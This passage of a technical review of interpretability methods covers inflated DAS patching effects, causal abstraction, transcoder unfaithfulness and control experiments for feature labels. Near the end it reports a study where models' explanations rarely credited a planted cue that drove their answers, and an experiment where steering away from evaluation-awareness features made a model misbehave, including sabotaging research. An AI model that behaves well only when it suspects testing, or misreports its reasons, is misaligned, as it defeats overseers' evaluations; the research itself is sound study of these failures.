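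Cross-entropy pushes DAS towards such directions. Suppose the model gives its answer to the source prompt a probability of 0.9. A patch that reproduces this exactly has a loss of 0.105, but one that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. DAS therefore favours the second patch, even though it makes the answer more likely than the source prompt does.

### How much comes from the objective

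Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state reproduces the source prompt's scores exactly. They call the resulting change the total effect. In fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they trained single directions with cross-entropy. The trained direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where they had found that some direction could exceed it. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the same initial directions to match the total effect, penalising the squared error, the median result was 3.0 per cent away from it.

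The problem persists on new prompts. On new templates for the name task, the directions DAS learned still had more than the total effect in all 13 cases with two names. Other differences between the prompts don't explain the excess either. In some grammar tasks, the prompts used different nouns as well as different numbers, as in "senators" and "minister". When only the number changed, the median effects were still 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect.

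In six smaller models, DAS had significantly more effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, where a location is one part of the sentence at one layer. For example, in a film review that includes the words "I cherished it", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's judgement by 9 per cent of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction there moved it by 86 per cent. Almost all of the difference disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the later attention patterns fixed. The DAS direction had made the last word attend more to "cherished".

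The choice of target mattered here too. Directions trained to match the total effect still had larger effects than whole-state patching, by a median of 9 per cent of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching at each location, the learned effects ended up close to that target, as expected from a search optimized to match it. The result shows that the objective largely determines the size of a learned effect, but not that the new directions represent the variable any better.

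These findings affect how to read published scores. CausalGym is a benchmark that uses 29 grammar tasks to rank methods for finding components. In its published results, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the positions of the base and source tokens, which matters on 19 tasks. With the error corrected, DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at the five model sizes they tested. Two methods that are not trained on the effect of the patch, linear probes and the difference between two groups' average activations, scored close to whole-state patching. Two other simple methods, which use only patterns in the activations, still scored low on most of these tasks.

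A well-known result about sentiment is weaker evidence. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single DAS direction scored 109.8 per cent in Pythia-1.4b. Their code patched the direction at every position in a layer. Patching the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 85.0 to 137.4, so the excess over 100 per cent could be due to chance. The direction was also trained only at the adjective, so the objective did not directly favour a large effect across the whole layer.

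### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Because two words may have to change together, also measure how much the location adds when patched along with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
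3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the patch with later attention patterns fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. Their results for the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" illustrate this check, with effects given as shares of the total effect.

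| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | – |

"Sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10 according to the whole-state reference, but a map of the learned effects alone would show the opposite order.

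The check measures the size of an effect but can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. In GPT-2, the check flags the suspicious MLP direction, because patching the whole MLP doesn't favour the wrong name at all. It also flags the residual-stream direction, which scored 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent for the whole state, even though Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses that direction. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the size of an effect, but not to reject the direction.

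The reference can also be too low because it misses effects that require three or more parts of the sentence to change together. If a location contains two real signals that cancel, whole-state patching measures only their net effect, so the check can't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu. The rule that the parts add up to the whole is only an approximation when a patch changes attention, and it needn't hold for sparse autoencoder features, which aren't perpendicular to one another. Whole-state patching is still a valid comparison in those cases because researchers measure its effect directly. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patches between prompts, in models without instruction tuning, so their figures don't show how much of the effect of steering or ablating a direction comes from the way researchers chose it.

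## Matching a network to an algorithm or to a substitute model

Researchers can show that a direction affects a model's answer without knowing how the network uses it. To find out, they often write down a simple algorithm, state which part of the network stands for each of its variables, and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. If it does, they credit each part with the role of its variable. This attribution can still be spurious, because a network can match the algorithm's responses without running it.

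### One interchange test

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

*Y*₁ = whether the first two shapes are the same

*Y*₂ = whether the last two shapes are the same

It answers "yes" if *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ agree. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. A simplified version codes a pentagon as 1, a triangle as 2 and a square as 3, and computes

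*p* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, *q* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|, *s* = |*p* − *q*| − 0.9(*p* + *q*)

The network answers "no" if *s* is above zero, which happens only when exactly one of *p* and *q* is 0. The alignment map matches these parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, *p* to *Y*₁ and *q* to *Y*₂. It translates 0 as "same" and both 1 and 2 as "different".

An interchange test of *Y*₂ has four steps:

1. The network processes a base input: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Then *p* is 0, *q* is 1 and *s* is 0.1, so it answers "no".
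2. It processes a source input: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Then *p* is 2, *q* is 0 and *s* is 0.2, so it again answers "no". The researcher saves *q*.
3. The network processes the base input again with *q* set to the saved 0. Now *s* is 0, and it answers "yes".
4. The researcher makes the matching change in the algorithm, setting *Y*₂ to "same" on the base input. *Y*₁ is already "same", so the algorithm answers "yes" too, and the network passes.

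This test is demanding because the correct answer after the swap is one that neither input gives by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes. Three shapes in four places make 81 inputs, so there are 81², or 6,561, tests of each variable. Another 81³, or 531,441, tests replace both variables at once, using two source inputs. The hand-built network passes them all. If a researcher had instead matched *q* to *Y*₁ and *p* to *Y*₂, the simplified network would pass only 51 per cent of the tests of *Y*₁, about what guessing would achieve.

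Causal abstraction is a stricter relation. It holds if, for every intervention the alignment map can translate, intervening on the network and then translating its whole state gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. Both the intermediate values and the answers must therefore agree.

### The case for causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues want explanations that people can follow and that are true of the network, and they offer causal abstraction as a definition of "true of the network". Without such a definition, they warn, researchers may tell "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings. They contrast causal abstraction with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's inputs and outputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside. Ablation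 changes the network's internals, but in their account it tests whether a network uses a concept, not how. An algorithm predicts a particular answer for every swap, so it can be wrong in many ways.

They also show that one theory covers patching, ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering as special cases, which makes results from different methods easier to compare. They don't want the theory to assume that networks store concepts as directions. Under the theory, researchers may re-describe a network's state in any way that loses no information, and they should use experiments to find out which descriptions are useful.

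### Other ways to test an explanation

In practice, IIA compares only final answers. Erik points out in an Alignment Forum post that a score of 100 per cent therefore doesn't establish causal abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables. For instance, if a network always gives the same answer, any algorithm that always gives that answer passes, whatever its intermediate steps.

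Causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, makes only swaps that should not change the answer if the explanation is correct. In the shapes network, *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 both mean "different", so a researcher may replace one with the other. If *q* is 1, *s* changes from −1.8 to −1.7 and the answer is still "yes", as the explanation predicts. Another test, local consistency, checks each step of the computation separately.

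| Test | What has to match | A doubtful explanation that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | The final answers of the network and the algorithm after matching swaps | One with invented steps that don't affect the answer |
| Causal scrubbing | The network's average output before and after swaps that the explanation permits | One that treats every detail as important and so permits no swaps |
| Local consistency | The next value in the network and in the algorithm | One that mentions only one of two duplicate mechanisms |

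Because causal scrubbing compares averages, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. It is stricter than IIA in another respect, because it makes a separate copy of a component for each path that leads from it, so a single test can mix values from more inputs. Erik concludes that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects, and doubts that the strictest is always best. For example, if one program simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and another does so with 32-bit numbers, their rounding errors grow until the final positions disagree completely. A test of outputs would then reject the second program as an explanation of the first, even though every step is nearly identical.

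### Two inputs that are always equal

An algorithm can pass every permitted test and still name the wrong cause. An online post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, makes this point with two inputs that always have the same value. Take a network that copies its first input into a hidden unit and outputs that unit:

*m* = *x*₁, *y* = *m*

The second input, *x*₂, does nothing. Now consider an algorithm that credits *x*₂ instead:

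*m*\* = *x*₂, *y*\* = *m*\*

| Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Intervention | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Hidden unit set to its value on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Hidden unit set to its value on (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), which never occurs | None | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are the only tests possible while the inputs stay equal, and the algorithm passes them all. It therefore counts as an abstraction of the network under the definition, even though it gets the cause of the output wrong.

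One objection is that every explanation needs a stated range of inputs. A reader of the post shows that for any explanation and any finite set of inputs, someone could build a network that fits the explanation on that set but not on one further input, and no test on the set could rule this out. Another reader adds that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, so explanations with a narrow range are worth having. On this view, the algorithm is acceptable if it comes with the condition *x*₁ = *x*₂.

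The post's author agrees that the condition makes the algorithm's predictions correct, but denies that this makes it a good explanation of the mechanism, even on equal inputs. Interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its answers, partly so that they can predict what it will do with new inputs. The author seems right about causal claims. The claim that *x*₂ caused the output implies something about what would happen if *x*₂ changed and *x*₁ didn't, and only unequal inputs can test that. Stating the range prevents a false prediction but doesn't correct the false causal claim. Researchers can usually run a network on unequal inputs even if none occur in their data.

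### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

The freedom to re-describe a network's state has a more general cost. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
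- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Because of the last condition, the theorem concerns how a network reaches its answers, not which answers it gives. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for large models. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition if rounding is ignored. The theorem covers only interventions that use values from real inputs, as patching does.

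The proof builds a suitable map one layer at a time. The map gives each state new coordinates. A patch replaces one coordinate and then applies the inverse map to find the corresponding state. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and two coordinates, the first of which stands for a variable in the algorithm.

1. Choose coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input, say (0.1, 0.1) for A and (0.2, 0.2) for B. There are always enough numbers for this, because no numbered list can contain all the real numbers. The first coordinate now carries complete information about the input, so the value of the algorithm's variable follows from it, whatever the variable is.
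2. Patch the first coordinate from B into A. The result, (0.2, 0.1), belongs to no ordinary state, so the map is free to assign it to any unused state. It also records which input was the base and which was the source, and this determines the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap.
3. Assign (0.2, 0.1) to an unused state that makes the network give that answer. The third condition ensures that one exists.

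Only the last step changes for a rival algorithm that predicts the opposite answer. The patched network agrees with whichever algorithm the researcher chose, because she built that algorithm's predictions into the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

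### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how easily maps of this kind can be learned. On a version of the shapes task that uses lists of numbers, they compared linear maps, which rotate or reflect the state as DAS does, with flexible maps computed by an invertible network. With linear maps, IIA for the two-variable algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most flexible maps still scored over 80 per cent.

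They then tested the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the two larger models learn the task in training, but with flexible maps, models of every size reached 100 per cent IIA while their weights were still random. The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained models.

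In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. They seem to reflect more closely what the model has learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

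Some matches were hard to learn. On the numbers task, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50 per cent even with flexible maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. On the name task, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. This test is a useful check because it exposed maps that had memorised their training examples.

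### Counting the explanations that fit

More than one explanation remains even when researchers are restricted to individual neurons and simple logic. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

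They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates. A single neuron can fit several labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If activations of 1 or more count as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if only 2 counts, it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some labels, but an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels remained for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

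They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its variables. They tested two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

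These are toy networks, and some of the 85 circuits may reflect real redundancy, since a network may use two circuits that can each compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions, and an explanation that lets us predict and control a model's behaviour may be good enough. This argument reasonably supports using the algorithm as a tool, but it gives little support to a claim about one component. If two explanations score perfectly, but a neuron computes AND in one and OR in the other, a perfect score can't be the reason for believing either.

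### Limits on the map

The usual remedy is to restrict which alignment maps are allowed. Requiring linear maps blocks the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but the researcher must assume that the network stores the variable linearly, which is often part of what she wants to find out. Geiger and colleagues fear this would rule out real structure, such as the "onion" representations that simple recurrent networks can learn, which linear maps can't separate. Requiring linearity also doesn't prevent all spurious results, since DAS uses linear maps and can still find directions with inflated effects.

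Preferring simple maps is more flexible. A researcher can report IIA for maps of increasing complexity and treat a high score from a simpler map as better evidence. But nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and a similar debate about probes ended without agreement. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' networks. They ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

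*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes another limit, which is that linguists' theories of sounds and word structure should determine in advance which maps are acceptable, so that an experiment can refute them. This makes it harder to adjust the map until it fits. But many behaviours, such as refusal, have no comparable theory, and a model may process language in a way that no linguist has described.

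Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without choosing an algorithm to compare them to. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably share an algorithm. On the name task, Pythia and GPT-2 models had an average similarity score of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the method requires knowing beforehand which components matter, and it doesn't show what any of them does.

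### When the substitute works differently

Instead of matching a network to an algorithm, some researchers replace part of it with a more readable model. One such model, the transcoder, is similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features at a time. Researchers can trace how these features affect one another much more easily than they can trace the original neurons. But while an SAE only describes a layer's state, a transcoder performs its own computation, which may differ from the layer's even if their outputs agree.

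Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units for each number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the training data so that one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appeared repeatedly. When this list made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises the list and outputs it whole. The original layer has no such unit. The transcoder learned one because training rewards it for using few features, and a single feature for the whole list replaces three separate ones.

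A simplified version shows how this misleads anyone looking for causes. Suppose the new feature's activity is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), the feature adds this amount to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active near the repeated list.

| First three inputs | Intervention | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | None | (1, 1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
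| (1, 1, 1) | New feature set to 0 | No such unit | (0, 0, 0) |

Ablating the feature proves that it causes all three outputs in the transcoder, but the same claim is false for the original layer. A researcher would also conclude that the third input affects the first output, which it never does in the original. She could find the mistake by changing the third input slightly in the original network and checking which outputs change.

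Olah suggests adding this check to training by penalising the transcoder when small input changes affect its outputs and the layer's outputs differently. In the toy example this removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. Features that are barely active but have large weights could make the penalty less effective. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because neurons that each take part in several features produce many small responses that an explanation should leave out. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and it doesn't measure how often transcoders for real language models contain memorised features like the one in the toy example.

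## When the effect is real but the label is wrong

Researchers can mislabel a component even when they experiment on the original network rather than a substitute. The statement "This direction controls refusal because it represents toxicity" contains two claims. The first is that changing the direction changes refusals, which ablation and patching can test. The second is that the direction has this effect because it carries information about toxicity, which the same experiments often leave untested.

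Suppose a unit *m* is 1 whenever a prompt mentions a certain minority group, and the model refuses whenever *m* is 1.

| Prompt | *m* | Ordinary run | *m* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the group | 1 | Refuses | Complies |
| Request for a recipe | 0 | Complies | Complies |
| Question about the group's history | 1 | Refuses | Complies |
| Insult aimed at a neighbour | 0 | Complies | Complies |

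A researcher who tests only insults aimed at the group and requests for recipes will find that *m* separates toxic prompts from harmless ones perfectly, and that setting it to 0 stops every refusal. She might reasonably call it the toxicity unit. The unit does cause the refusals, but the history question and the insult to a neighbour show that the name is wrong, because each of those prompts has only one of the two properties, toxicity or a mention of the group.

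### How components get their labels

Researchers usually label a component by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often ask a language model to write the descriptions and then test them on new text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this method to 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated each neuron most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6 per cent of the time for a model designed to have few active neurons at a time and 56.5 per cent for a small ordinary model.

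A description based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower interpretability scores on random text than on a mix that included the most strongly activating passages, although SAE features still scored better than the alternatives.

Even a perfect description of when a component is active doesn't show what effect it has. In the first toy network, the label "harmful request" would have scored perfectly for unit B, even though that unit is idle. Joshi and colleagues therefore class automatic descriptions as evidence of association. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reviews several studies that tested such labels causally. One found little causal effect behind even high-confidence descriptions of neurons. Another found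 that features that scored high for their response to inputs rarely scored high for their effect on outputs.

### Good scores on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features have no learned role for a label to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to check automated interpretability scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A large Llama model wrote a description of each of 100 features from every SAE. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words had activated the feature.

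The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

This control suggests why random networks can score well. They normally give a word the same starting vector each time it appears, and random weights can preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to find features for single words. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and the Llama model described it correctly. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was less accurate, referring to people or entities with authority over something.

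Features from the later layers of trained networks were less tied to single words, and some that responded to many different words still had accurate descriptions. An average score hides this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models. A label with a good score may describe a regularity in the text that the network doesn't use.

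### When steering contradicts the label

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested labels by steering models along the features' directions. One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated it most. If the label also described the feature's effect, adding the feature should have produced more disclaimers. On questions about the model's identity, disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of ordinary replies and in none when the researchers added the feature at a strength of 1,000. At a strength of 500, the model spoke as a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

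These interventions are strong, since the typical length of the state in Qwen was about 1,600. They also don't show that such switches are common. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, largely because the text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style.

The labels also failed to predict what happened when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre filled with placeholder text. A strict detector found such text in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the length and direction of the state by the same amount. The damage therefore depended on which directions the researchers changed, and not only on how much they changed the state.

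### A cause known in advance

A label is easier to test when researchers already know that the variable it names affects the model. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, created such a case by adding a cue to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Adding it raised the rate of choosing that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

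When the models were then asked why they had chosen the option, their explanations attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 per cent of cases respectively. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or it may use the cue without the text mentioning it. Reading more explanations can't show which is the case, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

The experiments compare two prompts that have the same answer to explain but cues naming different wrong options. The metric is how far an intervention moves the probabilities for the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the change produced by swapping the cue in the prompt.

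### Subtracting the effect of a control

An intervention can move this metric for reasons unrelated to the cue. A specificity control is a comparison intervention that matches the tested one as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in the claim. Eftekharizadeh defines specificity as

specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of its control

Suppose patching a component moves the metric by 0.30 and the control moves it by 0.24. The specificity is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The 0.30 effect is evidence that changing the component matters, but only the 0.06 difference is evidence for the label.

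Eftekharizadeh applied this idea to three kinds of evidence that researchers often use to claim that a model uses a variable.

| Evidence | Encouraging result | Other possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for writing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Transport | Copying states from the answer run changes the explanation | Any foreign state would change it | States from a run with a different cue |
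| Recoverability | A direction predicts which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a random direction with similar geometry |

The attribution method worked where the effect was large. In an earlier test with a different cue, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. In the test on the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as the random ones. But on a separate set of questions, that ratio was 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its spread across questions. Both figures had to be at least 2. The evidence was too weak to distinguish components that carry the cue from components that help to write any explanation.

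**Transport.** Copying states from the answer run into the explanation run moved the metric by 0.194 when the states came from a run with the original cue, and by 0.189 when they came from a run with the other cue. The part of the effect that doesn't depend on the cue is the average, (0.194 + 0.189)/2 = 0.1915, and the part that does is half the difference, (0.189 − 0.194)/2 = −0.0025. Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of the cue. The code had wrongly copied states from the words of the cue onto unrelated words. After this was corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

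A cue that recommended a nonexistent option produced a generic effect about ten times as large as the corrected effect, but no detectable effect that depended on which cue the copied states carried.

### The direction with scrambled labels

To measure how easily the cue could be recovered from the model's state, Eftekharizadeh compared the states on each question under two different cues, subtracting one from the other. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a separate effect for each option (A, B, C and so on) to these differences. Subtracting one option's effect from another's gives a direction for that pair. On new questions, the fitted effects accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the differences, so the cue was very easy to recover.

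The next experiment changed the state along the cue direction and measured the effect on the explanation. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the state's component along that direction moved the metric by 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent of the effect of swapping the cue. The controls erased other directions in the same way, with three random draws.

| Direction erased | Effect | Specificity of the cue direction against it |
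|---|---|---|
| Cue direction | 0.0028 | – |
| Random direction with similar geometry | −0.0010 to −0.0003 | 0.0032 to 0.0038 |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0017 to 0.0022 | 0.0007 to 0.0011 |

The cue direction had a reliably larger effect than the random direction in all three draws. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels, which was fitted the same way after the options were shuffled separately for each question, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the cue direction's effect. The standard, fixed in advance, was that a control must reproduce less than half, even at the upper end of the uncertainty. An experiment with only the random direction would not have revealed the problem. A difference in edit size doesn't explain the result, because erasing the scrambled direction changed the state by about as much as erasing the cue direction.

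Erasing the scrambled control's direction may remove some information about the cue. That direction is still a combination of differences between states with different cues, and the options' effects account for about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences, so it probably lies mostly within the part of the state that distinguishes the options. The result is therefore strong evidence that most of the effect doesn't depend on having the right labels, but weaker evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the cue. Eftekharizadeh also notes that the scrambled data contain many more pairings of options than the real data, so the control differs from the original in more than its labels.

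The other two models didn't meet the standard either. Erasing the cue direction in Qwen3-1.7B had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the state's value along the cue direction with its value under the other cue had a statistically significant effect, but it was only about 0.01 per cent as large as the effect of swapping the cue itself.

### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the value along the cue direction moved the metric by 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). The scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of this effect and the random direction at most 4 per cent, so the result passed in all three draws.

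But the interventions weren't the same size. Two directions of equal length can produce unequal edits, because the state's value may vary a lot along one and hardly at all along the other. Here the edit along the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the scrambled edit and twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit as large as the cue edit would have reproduced about half of the effect, which is close to the limit. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without adjusting for edit size and recommends that researchers always measure how much each intervention changes the state.

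Swapping the cue also changes both which option it names and whether it agrees with the answer the model has to explain. The original cue agrees with that answer, while the other cue contradicts it. Even with edits of equal size, the result could reflect this agreement rather than which option the cue named, so the label "cue identity" would still be doubtful.

### Why failing a control doesn't rule out a cause

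The cue still affects the explanation, despite these failures. Swapping the cue in the prompt changes the probabilities for the explanation's first word, and Eftekharizadeh measures all the other effects in units of that change. The text of the cue must therefore influence that word by some route that the experiments did not find, whether that route depends on the option the cue names or on whether the cue agrees with the answer.

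The researchers had searched only a small part of the network. The recoverability test changed one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The influence might pass through another direction, through several positions together or through a nonlinear code. The attribution and transport tests used small samples from one model, and the corrected transport result is still consistent with a cue-specific effect about 2 per cent the size of the natural effect.

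Eftekharizadeh therefore reports each failure as "not established" for the route tested. Showing that a route has no effect would require a specificity close enough to zero, and measured precisely enough, to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to that route.

### Named features against random ones

AI developers have used random features as controls when steering their own models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which is called evaluation awareness.

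Anthropic tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model wrote that it was probably being tested, and it never took a misaligned action. Anthropic then steered it away from directions associated with evaluation awareness. Some were SAE features, such as one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Others were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Steering away from any of these directions made the model mention testing less often, and steering away from some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios.

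Steering at the same strength along ten random SAE features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that a push of that size doesn't by itself make the model misbehave. However, the strengths match only for the SAE features, because Anthropic didn't scale the directions from contrasting prompts to a standard length.

Random features are a weak control for the label, because they probably have little in common with evaluation awareness. A stricter control would use features for related ideas, such as suspicion or fiction, or mix up the contrasting prompts before calculating their difference, as in Eftekharizadeh's scrambled control. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the passages that activate the features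 refer to good or bad conduct. However, that argument relies on when the features are active, which was a poor guide to what the disclaimer feature did in Qwen.

The effect also varied between tests. The same kind of steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but left it at zero on scenarios about financial crime. To find out whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic examined 1,000 ordinary replies from an earlier version of the model. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the features' activity predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly.

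## Chance findings and unstated assumptions

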